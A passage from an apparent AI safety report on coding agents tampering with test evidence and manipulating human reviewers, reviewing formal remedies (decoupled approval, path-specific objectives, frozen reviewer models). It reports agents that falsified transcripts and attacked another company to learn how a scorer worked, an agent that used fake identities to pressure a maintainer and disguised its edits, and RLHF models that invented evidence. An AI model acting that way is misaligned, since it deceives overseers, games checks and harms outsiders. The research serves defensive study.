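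A coding agent whose change is under review is an interested party, like the CFO, so these results are fairly encouraging for gates that use the stronger models. They are less encouraging if the agent can present its case through someone who seems to have no stake. The GPT-6 models and Opus yielded almost only to the complaint that they hadn't been cautious enough, while Sonnet, Haiku and Google's Gemma also yielded to pressure to be less cautious. If that pattern carried over to code review, pressure could push a GPT-6 or Opus reviewer into rejecting sound changes but would rarely get a bad one approved.

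The study has no correct answers to compare estimates against, so it can measure how far they move but not whether they get worse. Each challenge was a single unsupported assertion, and an agent that could write at length or try again after a refusal might be more persuasive than the CFO was. When models revised an estimate, they usually presented the new figure as a fresh calculation from the case materials, and most revisions didn't mention the challenger, so anyone who later read the file might not learn that there had been any pressure.

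### Whether dishonesty is cheaper

Greater capability makes a given task easier to do honestly, which would reduce tampering if tasks stayed the same, but people give more capable agents harder tasks. Some tasks are impossible, often because somebody made a mistake in setting them up, and honest work on them earns no reward however capable the agent is. With the payoffs in the billing example, a detector that catches 30% of altered reports is enough to make honest work the better choice when the task is possible. When it is impossible, the detector has to catch 90% before giving up is better for the agent than tampering.

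Influencing a reviewer also takes a language model very little effort. It can write another thousand words in seconds, which she then needs several minutes to read.

Developers can make dishonesty less worthwhile for an agent by monitoring it and by training it to be reluctant to deceive. A reluctant agent will do the harder work instead of telling an easy lie. Experiments are needed to show how well that reluctance holds when an honest attempt keeps failing.

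### What training makes of an incentive

An instrumental control incentive in the causal diagram is defined only in terms of optimal policies. Trained models are rarely optimal, so a real coding agent might never discover that it can edit the logs.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) answer part of this objection by distinguishing two senses of "incentive". Convergence incentives concern the policy that training approaches in the limit, while update incentives concern the direction in which each training step pushes the policy, even when the policy is far from optimal. Update incentives are aligned if the expected step never lowers the approval that the policy would earn from uncorrupted feedback.

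A small calculation shows how a poor policy can have a bad update incentive. Let p be the probability that the agent tampers, set by one adjustable number z through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and suppose tampering earns r more reward than honest work. Policy-gradient training changes z in the direction that raises expected reward. On average, the change is proportional to

r · p(1 − p).

If r is positive, this is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so each step makes tampering more likely on average. The agent does not need to be optimal or know what reward is for this to happen.

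But the steps are tiny when p is tiny. An agent that starts by tampering once in a thousand attempts needs about nine times as much training to reach one in two as an agent that starts at once in a hundred. If p is exactly 0, training never produces tampering. So the objection still has some force for agents that would never try tampering by themselves. Language models are unlikely to be such agents, because they have learned from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery, excuses and doctored records.

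Uesato and colleagues add that tampering depends on a system's capability as well as its incentives. An incentive that has no effect on a weak system may therefore lead a stronger one to tamper. In their simulated 3D world, standard reinforcement learning produced agents that tampered.

#### Reviewers who were paid to be right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes a model better at winning approval than at being right. They compared models before and after training, on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

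For the questions, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users pick the better of two replies, and another on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to learn a reward from. Reviewers in a pilot had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as reviewers agreed with each other.

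Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience gave the final verdicts. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. All of them earned more for correct judgements, so they resembled a reviewer at a gate much more closely than the participants in the persuasion experiments did.

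| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Reviewers' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ChatbotArena | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval rose in every case while correctness hardly changed. In the second row, reviewers of the trained model did worse than chance. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers, their most serious mistake, rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

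The trained question-answering models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Some of its programs passed every test the reviewers wrote but were still wrong. In this report's terms, passing those tests with wrong programs is mostly gaming, because the test results were accurate but the reviewers had tested too little. Inventing evidence is closer to reviewer manipulation.

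This is what we would expect from the theory of Lang and colleagues when reviewers see only part of what matters, and it happened under a standard training method without anyone trying to produce it. It doesn't show what goals, if any, the models had. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. The models may have contained nothing like a plan to mislead, or the probe may have learned to recognise something else.

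The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and the time limits were tight. Reviewers with an hour per program would surely have caught more.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. A company that spot-checks a few reviewers could easily miss this. Because a language model played the users, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people are susceptible.

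### Agents that wanted to know how a scorer worked

Later evidence comes from much larger models working for days at a time. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

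METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looks at why they did it. METR evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They set out to deceive this scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

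METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the attackers who joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, about 60 of them as their main reason. About 30 mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore largely an attempt to learn about a gate. Some agents also tried observation tampering themselves. In at least 96 transcripts, the record of what an agent had run was false in places, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious trial. When agents explained their interest in altering transcripts, they always wrote about tricking the automated scorer, never people.

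OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check that the agents feared, and they could have passed just by submitting their flags. An accurate causal diagram of the evaluation would have shown no path from transcript to verdict, and therefore no incentive to tamper with the transcript, but the agents acted on a mistaken picture of the evaluation. This counts against the idea that only near-optimal agents are dangerous, because these agents were far from optimal and attacked another company anyway. It also means that even if a designer has ruled out an incentive to tamper in the real system, agents may still tamper because they misunderstand that system.

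Some agents ran experiments that risked ruining their own task in order to get information for the others, and 21 of the 100 attackers gave helping their peers or the group as one of their reasons. They did not behave as though each cared only about its own verdict. One researcher noted that these agents had learned to collaborate in certain kinds of training, which might explain this. The assumption that the agent's objective depends on the verdict is at best a simplification of whatever produced this behaviour.

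Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the behavior either. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the specified weakness, and in the transcripts METR checked for this, agents often wrote that what they were doing was not intended.

The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or how the agents would have acted in other circumstances. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The figures on motives are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail. It was also the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives it.

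### An agent that put pressure on a maintainer

Later that month, a different agent tried to get past a human reviewer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could solve simulated hacking challenges. It had given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

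In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The project accepts outside changes only if a maintainer approves them, and the agent couldn't alter that rule. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. After someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

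The fake identities made one interested party look like several independent people. This fits the pattern in the audit study, where a challenger with no visible stake had more influence than the client's CFO. This time the reviewer was human, and the tactic didn't work.

The motive is clearer here than in many experiments. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the deception to the agent's pursuit of its assigned challenge. The agent needed the maintainer's approval to solve that challenge, so the case doesn't depend on whether reward becomes a model's goal. The agent also seems to meet Ward and colleagues' proposed test for intending the approval, since it would have had no use for the fake identities if the maintainer would have approved without them.

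Agents misbehaved partly because they saw no honest way to solve the task, as at OpenAI. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to wrongly believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

The incident doesn't show that an agent would defy an explicit ban on manipulating people, because AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI explains that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. The evidence is also mixed on whether the agent knew that the maintainer was real. If it thought the whole exchange was part of a simulation, the incident shows only that it was willing to manipulate a fictional character, though the maintainer received the messages either way.

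Ten runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, under conditions that developers don't offer the public. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several cases came close to causing it, because an alert person stopped the agent rather than a technical barrier.

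## Objectives that give no credit for influence over evidence or reviewers

In the billing example, altering the test report was the agent's best option until we computed its utility from the verdict that an unaltered channel would have produced. In several designs that generalise this change, developers give the agent an objective under which it gains nothing by influencing the evidence or the reviewer, though it may still be able to do so. Everitt and colleagues favour this over isolating or encrypting the reward process because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find ways around most such defences.

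The approach works only if the agent pursues the objective its developers chose. If a user tells a language model to get a change merged, the model may pursue the real verdict regardless of its training objective.

### Two ways to keep a variable out of the objective

Nearly all the designs that Everitt and colleagues analyse use one of two techniques. The first is to evaluate future situations with the current version of a sensitive variable. Suppose the billing agent plans a year of changes, and the reviewer's standards may shift during that time. If the agent judges every planned change by her current standards, softening them in March doesn't raise the score of the changes planned for April.

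The drawback is that the agent's objective changes whenever her standards do, so it may build something in January and tear it down in February. In a gridworld from Everitt and colleagues, the reward function at first mistakenly favours rocks over diamonds, and a user corrects it if the agent passes her. An agent that anticipates how the correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its present objective were permanent has no reason to avoid her, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. A company that wants its reviewer to keep learning should therefore avoid agents that anticipate such changes, because they gain by keeping her standards fixed.

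An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function can still have a reason to cause them unless the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. A file of parameters could plausibly meet this condition, but a reviewer does not, because she also assigns work and advises colleagues. An agent could therefore gain from influencing her even if its objective gave no weight to her future verdicts.

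The other method is to base the objective on a hidden variable that the agent can learn about but can't affect. For example, the agent could pursue what the company really wanted from the change and treat the reviewer's comments only as information about that. Distorting her comments wouldn't change the objective, and it would leave the agent with less information about it.

But nobody observes the target directly, so the agent can't learn from data how the comments relate to it, and the designer has to specify this relation. Designers often assume that people usually act sensibly to get what they want. This assumption doesn't hold for comments from a reviewer whom the agent has misled or worn out, so the agent could draw the wrong conclusions from them. Objectives of this kind also tend to take more computation.

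### Rewarding the whole history

A gate that uses only the final test report cannot account for how the report was produced. A history-based reward depends on everything the agent has done and observed. Everitt and colleagues prove that if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, there is a history-based reward that avoids the tampering problem. It gives reward only as long as every action matches that policy. In the fake-diamond gridworld, it would reward an agent that steps up, steps right and stops, but give nothing to an agent that added fake diamonds.

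Taken literally, this is useless, because anyone who could write down the right policy could run it without training an agent. A more practical gate would check the agent's commands along with the test report and reject any change whose history includes an edit to the logging code. Its designers wouldn't need to specify the one right sequence of commands, but the gate would have to detect tampering in commands that nobody had anticipated.

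It would also need an accurate record of the commands. In the formal model, the reward function has the true history by assumption, but a company gets its record from another piece of software. Some of the agents that METR investigated falsified this kind of record. Reading the history therefore helps only if the company protects the command log better than it protects the test report.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

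Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box, which bases reward on the agent's beliefs, works in two steps. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and its utility then depends on the state of the world according to that model. If a sound billing change is worth 1 and a faulty one 0, the agent's utility after a history h is

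P(the change is sound | h).

An agent that forges a clean report has the forgery in its history, so the report doesn't raise its probability that the change is sound, because the report would be clean either way. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. While they are out of sight, he judges their well-being by his beliefs about them, so he wants to avoid delusions about their condition.

Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples, not a general proof, and acknowledges that an agent might try a delusion box to learn how it works. The designer also has to describe what matters before the agent has built its model. If nothing in the model matches the description of a "sound change", the objective has nothing to refer to.

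Everitt and colleagues add that the proposal works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. In their example, an agent stores 90% confidence in one state of the world as the numbers (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the same confidence might appear as (0.1, 0.9), and a reward function that still used the old reading would encourage the opposite behaviour. A fixed gate makes this problem worse because it can't adapt to the new encoding. Reading beliefs from a language model is also difficult in practice. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on models that had learned to mislead reviewers, and it did no better than chance.

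The beliefs must also contain the relevant fact. Learning to predict future observations trains a model to track whether refunds work only if some possible observation would reveal it. If no test covers refunds and no complaint reaches the model, even a perfect reading of its beliefs may give the gate no information about whether refunds work.

The gate's threshold also affects whether the agent keeps testing. Suppose the agent thinks its change is 60% likely to be sound. If the gate approves anything above 50%, the agent can only lose approval by running another test, so it does best not to run one. If the gate requires 95%, the agent has to keep testing until it is nearly certain. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point when they suggest rewarding the agent only once it is clear that the task is complete.

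### Judging by what a safe policy would have led to

A counterfactual reward uses a "safe policy" that the designer fixes in advance and that should influence the feedback as little as possible. The agent can follow any policy, but it scores its results with the reward function that would have existed if it had followed the safe one. In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, an agent following the safe policy walks to the user and stays there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections predicts that she would then have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers diamonds, whatever has happened to its actual reward function.

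At the merge gate, the safe policy might be to submit the code with a standard log and answer factual questions. The agent would then seek approval by the standards the reviewer would have held if it had followed that policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that, under assumptions such as privacy, such an agent has only one instrumental reason to influence the actual feedback, which is to make it more informative about the feedback it would have received under the safe policy. They note that even this can be a problem, because an agent might interrogate someone forcefully to find out what she wants.

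The design also assumes that the reviewer works the same way in the real and imagined cases, since the agent has to predict one from the other. And it can lead the agent to ignore real corrections. Suppose an unusual feature of the agent's code makes the reviewer realise that refunds must be rounded differently from invoices. She would not have thought of this under the safe policy, so the agent's objective gives it no reason to comply.

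### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), treats several of these proposals as versions of one method. The method applies to "delicate" parts of the world, which are both subtle (hard to write a good reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on them can easily do harm).

A state can be subtle because people have no defensible ranking of its values, as with a person's political views, or because the law forbids rewarding influence on it, as with some market prices. It can also be subtle because the reward would be unenforceable, as with the evidence channel. The company knows it wants accurate logs, but a gate whose only information about the logs is their contents can't penalize a good forgery. A reviewer's trust is subtle because nobody can say exactly how much of it an agent deserves.

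Let Z be the delicate state, a the action under consideration and ā a default action. An ordinary agent chooses a to maximise the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), where Z(a) is the delicate state that results from a. A path-specific agent maximises

𝔼[U(a, Z(ā))].

The rest of the world responds to the action the agent is considering, but Z takes the value it would have had under the default. This modified problem has no directed path from the action to Z, so by the path test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. When the agent makes a series of decisions, the calculation evaluates each one assuming the agent will follow its current policy afterwards.

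#### The barging example

An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can barge the person into a river, which earns nothing by itself but clears the short path. The delicate state is the person's position. Farquhar and colleagues also define a true score that subtracts 11 for barging, and they assume the designers don't have this score.

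| Agent | What it does | Reward | Designers' true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long path, or the short path if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path. Under that assumption, the short path achieves nothing even after barging, so the agent chooses the long path. It earns less reward than the standard agent, as it should, because the reward leaves out something the designers care about.

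The error-prone agent sometimes barges by accident. The person is then in the river, so the agent evaluates its next step from that state and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues regard this as desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to what has happened without having planned it. An agent that never used the short path would have a lower true score.

#### Choosing the default

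They describe three ways to estimate what the delicate state would have been:

- A policy baseline simulates how the state would have developed under a hypothetical policy that the designers trust.
- A state baseline applies a rule for how the state usually changes by itself.
- A fixed baseline keeps the state as it was at some earlier point, such as the start of the task.

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it needs a good simulation of the whole system. A fixed baseline needs only a record of the earlier state and suits states that change little. Decoupled approval, a training method that Uesato and colleagues proposed, counts as a policy baseline that uses the agent's own policy.

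Whatever the method, the substituted value must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, or the incentive to influence the channel returns. If the company estimated the channel's normal behaviour from last week's logs, an agent that had tampered with those logs would also have altered the baseline.

### Applying the method to the evidence channel

The evidence channel is easier to handle because the company can often run the default instead of imagining it. It can keep a copy of the test suite and logging code from before the agent started, run that copy on the agent's new code, and train the agent on the resulting verdict. With this fixed baseline, the agent gets no credit for editing the tests, though it can still edit them.

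However, a fixed baseline can penalize honest work. Suppose the task requires renaming a function that the old tests call. A sound change then fails the old tests, and a competent engineer would update them. If 70% of sound changes break the old tests, honest work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 − 3 = −0.3 with the earlier payoffs, so the agent does better by doing nothing. A policy baseline could avoid this by using the tests as a trusted engineer would have left them, but somebody would have to work out what those tests would be.

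The agent is willing to take the short path once the person is in the river, and the same willingness to exploit existing damage is worrying at the gate. Suppose a disk fault, or another agent, has already broken the logging so that every report comes back clean. If the baseline is the current state of the channel, submitting no work is worth 10 and honest work only 7. The agent still has no reason to break the channel itself, but it gains more by exploiting the damage than by working honestly. A baseline from before the fault restores the original values, 0 for no work and 6 for honest work. For an evidence channel, the company should therefore fix the baseline at a state it has checked, and not update it at every step.

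### Why the reviewer is harder

We can't set the reviewer's state H to its default value, because the gate relies on H changing as she reads the evidence and forms a belief about the code. If the default action is to submit nothing, then under the default H she has read nothing about the change, and her verdict would be the same for sound and faulty code. If that verdict is a rejection, honest work is worth −3.

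One remedy is to divide H into how the reviewer judges in general, including her attention, standards and trust in the agent, and what she believes about this particular change. The designer can treat the general part as delicate and let the belief respond to the evidence as usual. An agent then gains nothing by sending thirty trivial requests to tire her, because the objective uses the attention she would have had without them. Praise that works by increasing her goodwill towards the agent fails for the same reason.

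The agent can still gain from a misleading cover note. The note that leaves out the failed refund test works by altering what the reviewer believes about this change, and the designer still gives credit for that kind of influence so that honest evidence can count. A proof that she can't follow works the same way. The designer could block this influence by replacing everything the agent writes to her with a neutral summary, but then the agent would also get no credit for a clear and accurate explanation.

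Path-specific objectives can separate two influences only if they follow different arrows in the causal diagram. Informing and manipulating a reviewer often use the same words, sent through the same channel, to change the same belief. Separating them would require finer nodes, such as one for beliefs she forms by checking evidence and another for beliefs she forms because a note sounds confident. Whoever draws those nodes must decide which influences are legitimate, and existing definitions of manipulation differ on that. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to treat as delicate is ethically complicated. They add that the method requires observing the delicate state at least partly, which is hard for something like a belief.

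The division also withholds credit for some good influence. Teaching the reviewer how the billing module works changes how she judges in general, so the objective gives the agent no reason to do it. It is also unclear whether the objective should use her judgment from before or after she learns something. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem in a formal model where a person's values can change over time, and the same event can score differently under each set of values. It compares eight natural notions of alignment and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. Choosing a baseline for a reviewer therefore involves a trade-off that better estimation wouldn't remove.

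### What experiments can't measure

Experiments alone generally can't determine the value of a path-specific objective when effects extend beyond one step. Suppose the agent replaces a short billing module with a long one. The objective counts the new module's effect on the next test results but excludes the effect of tiring the reviewer who reads it. Calculating its value therefore requires knowing how she would judge the long module's test results with the attention she would have had after reading the short one.

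The company could study the two halves in separate trials, but combining them requires an assumption about how the same reviewer would have responded in both situations. No trial can test that assumption, because she can't go through the same afternoon under both conditions. In a simulation, designers can build in the assumption or rerun the same events with one thing changed, but outside simulations they have to estimate.

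*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a partial answer for recommender systems. Under certain assumptions, a 2022 method by Carroll and others can infer a user's hidden opinions from gradual shifts in her behaviour over a long series of interactions, and so estimate what she would have clicked on if the system had not influenced her. A merge reviewer gives far fewer verdicts than a user gives clicks, so there would be less data for inferring the reviewer's opinions.

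Even a poor estimate removes the incentive to influence the delicate state, in the formal sense, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. But it changes what the agent works for. If the estimate describes a more lenient reviewer than the real one, the agent will learn to do work that the real reviewer would reject.

### Harm without an incentive

A path-specific agent has no incentive to influence the delicate state but may still change it while pursuing something else, so the method is safe only if the state is stable, meaning that unmotivated behaviour is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily for someone who presses the right spots but not for someone who fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. The method suits systems with similar protection, such as requiring a user to type "Delete my_repo" before a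 deletion, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop anyone who wants to delete the files.

They tested the method in a simulated recommender system whose environment turned out to be unstable. Neural networks chose among ten types of article for ten types of user and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in the types of article they had seen. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replaced the worst. This selection could favour networks that made their users more predictable.

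The path-specific versions computed the selection score as if users' preferences had stayed at their starting values, had developed under random recommendations, or had shifted slightly towards each user's favourite topic. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the random-recommendation baseline slowed it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, which was intended, because the designers considered it fair to win users with good service.

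Preferences still drifted under every version. They drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random and no network learned anything, because just seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic. An accurate recommender caused faster drift by showing people the same topics more often. The experiment supports the claim that removing the incentive reduces influence. But the simulation used an assumed rule for how preferences respond, so it doesn't show how much real people's tastes would drift.

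A reviewer's trust is probably unstable in the same way. An agent with no incentive to influence her vigilance will still reduce it by submitting sound changes month after month, and better work will reduce it faster. An evidence channel seems easier to stabilise, since Farquhar and colleagues suggest that stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that people can isolate. Stability is hard to prove in either case, because a single bad outcome would refute it, however many good ones came before.

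#### Penalising the change itself

Carey defines a separate "impact incentive" to cover side effects. Roughly, an agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. The variable need not help the agent. In the graph, it is enough that the decision can affect both the variable and the utility, even if no path leads from one to the other.

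Designers can reduce side effects by subtracting from the agent's utility a penalty that grows with the variable's distance from the baseline. Carey notes that this creates a new instrumental control incentive, because the agent gains by holding the variable in place. If the billing agent were penalized whenever the reviewer's standards changed, it would have a reason to keep her from taking a course that might raise them.

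He therefore recommends penalties when designers know how the variable should behave and want to prevent drift from any source, and path-specific objectives when they are concerned about deliberate manipulation and accept other changes. By this standard, a penalty suits the evidence channel, because the company wants to keep it accurate whoever disturbs it. A path-specific objective suits the reviewer, because she should be free to change her mind. The penalty would need its own measurement of whether the channel had changed, and the agent could have a reason to tamper with that measurement.

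The line between an incentive and a side effect can also depend on what we model as the agent. Carey considers a system that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it can have an incentive to influence the next state of the world, but if we model only the part that picks the action, its effect on the next state is a side effect. The physical system is the same either way, and any harm it does could be just as finely tuned to its objective. A diagram that shows no incentive is therefore weak reassurance if another reasonable diagram of the same system shows one.

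### A frozen model of the reviewer

Developers can also train the agent on the verdicts that a model of the reviewer predicts, so that the reward does not depend on changes in the real reviewer. *Agent Incentives* proposes this for a recommender system, which would be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user. The system would then have no incentive to change the user's opinions, but it would still have an incentive to recommend things the user likes, because doing so increases the predicted clicks.

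The model has to predict how the original user would respond, excluding the effect of earlier recommendations. *Agent Incentives* suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if it appeared alone. For a merge gate, the company could collect verdicts from rested reviewers who examine one change at a time and don't know which agent wrote it. It could then train a model on those verdicts and freeze it, so that tiring or charming the real reviewer would no longer improve the agent's score.

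But a frozen reviewer model is also a fixed gate that depends on its inputs. A forged test report looks as clean to the model as it would to the human reviewer. The model may also reproduce the human reviewer's weaknesses. If reviewers tended to approve changes with long, confident notes, the model will predict approval for such notes, and training will teach the agent to write them. The model may also have weaknesses of its own, such as phrases that raise the score it gives but would mean nothing to a person.

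The question-answering experiments by Wen and colleagues came close to this design, because the models could not influence the people whose judgements had shaped the reward. The models still became better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. A model can learn to mislead people without an incentive to influence any particular person if misleading arguments score well with a model of people's preferences.

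One response is to make the frozen model less sensitive to features that shouldn't matter. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the model's internal representation of a response into a part that should determine the score and a part that shouldn't, then trains the second part to carry as little information about the score as possible. It tests the method on distractions such as response length and agreement with the user's opinion. The method targets weaknesses that developers already know about, but an agent in training may find others.

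Frozen models also go out of date. If the company learns that its refund code exposes customers' card numbers, its reviewer will start looking for that problem, but the model will keep applying her old standards until somebody retrains it. If the agent has influenced her newer verdicts, retraining on them would bring that influence into the model.

Unlike a human reviewer, a frozen model can judge the same change twice without the first verdict affecting the second. The company can therefore compare its verdicts with and without the agent's cover note. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) uses a related comparison to make a language model's own reports resist pressure from users. The reference is what the model would report in a version of the context without the pressure. The aim is for reports to respond to genuine evidence but not to pressure, prestige or changes of phrasing.

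Testing this requires cases in which evidence and pressure are clearly distinct. In the benchmark, the same disagreement from a user counts as evidence if the stated reliability of the source is high enough, and as pressure otherwise. A merge gate has no stated reliability for the agent's cover note, because the agent is the source and its reliability is part of what the gate has to check.

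## Keeping an action from affecting its own approval

An agent can influence a reviewer's verdict only before she gives it, for example with a misleading cover note. A developer can therefore have her judge each action before it takes effect, or train the agent on her verdict about a different action from the one it carried out. Either way, an action can't improve its own verdict by corrupting the gate.

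### Approval before execution

Suppose the billing agent is considering an edit to the logging code. In a scheme that Uesato and colleagues call human-in-the-loop approval, the agent first describes the edit in text, the reviewer scores the description, and the agent then carries out the edit. Training makes high-scoring proposals more frequent. An edit that would make every later report clean can't raise its own score this way, because the reviewer scores it before it takes effect. The reviewer can also block the edit by giving it a low score.

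Her score has to reflect the action's long-term consequences, because training favours the action that scores best now and doesn't add up later scores. Uesato and colleagues assume that she knows the environment well enough to judge those consequences.

The agent can still influence the score in two ways. An earlier action may have corrupted the information the reviewer now relies on. For example, if she approved the logging edit on Monday, she reviews Tuesday's proposals with a false log. The agent also writes the proposal, and might describe the logging edit as a removal of duplicate lines. Another drawback is that the agent has to wait for her at every step.

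### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval removes the waiting. In its basic form, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The agent's policy picks an action to execute, a.
2. The same policy, in the same situation, independently picks a second action, the query k.
3. The agent executes a, and the reviewer scores how good k would have been.
4. Her score reaches the training program, possibly after a has corrupted it.
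5. Training makes k more or less likely according to that score and ignores a.

If the action taken and the action queried were always the same, this would be ordinary training on approval. Because they are picked independently, a query about editing the score file is no more likely to come up when the agent has just edited that file. The inflated score therefore goes to whichever action was queried.

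The reviewer can take her time to answer, but she has to imagine the results of actions that nobody has carried out. Her verdict also can't serve as permission, because it concerns action k and the agent has already executed action a. Decoupled approval is a training method, so the merge gate still needs a verdict on the actual change.

### Why an equal corruption cancels

Let δ(k) be the reviewer's true score for the query, and suppose the executed action adds an amount c to whatever score comes next. The amount can depend on a but not on k. Policy-gradient training changes the policy's parameters in proportion to the recorded score times ∇log π(k), where π(k) is the probability of choosing k and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the parameters. On average, the change is proportional to

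𝔼[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = 𝔼[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + 𝔼[c] · 𝔼[∇log π(k)].

The last term splits into a product because a and k are independent. Its second factor is zero, since

𝔼[∇log π(k)] = Σ π(k) · ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the average update is the same as it would have been without corruption.

We can check this with two actions, repairing the code and editing the score file. The reviewer scores the repair at 1 and the edit at 0, but the edit adds 5 to the next recorded score. Let p be the probability of the edit, set by one adjustable number as before. Under ordinary training on approval, the edit receives a score of 5 and the repair receives 1, so the average change in that number is proportional to 4p(1 − p) and the agent learns to edit. Under decoupled approval, the recorded score averages 5p for a query about the edit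 and 1 + 5p for a query about the repair. The edit's average is always 1 lower, so the average change is proportional to −p(1 − p) and the agent learns to repair.

The cancellation holds only on average. In a round where the agent edits the file and the query is also about the edit, training reinforces the edit. Other rounds offset this, but the corruption adds noise. The proof also compares updates rather than final policies, and for neural networks, Uesato and colleagues can't prove that training ends at the policy the reviewer would like best.

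A designer can't tell what an algorithm will favour from its reward alone, because the details of how it learns matter too. Another version of the algorithm uses Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly. It needs a correction because some actions come up as queries more often than others. Without the correction, it can converge on tampering, even though the feedback is the same.

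### The Unlock Door experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, the simulated world that stores feedback in blocks the agent can push. In the Unlock Door task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each in a large room. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first. An episode counts as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

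| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
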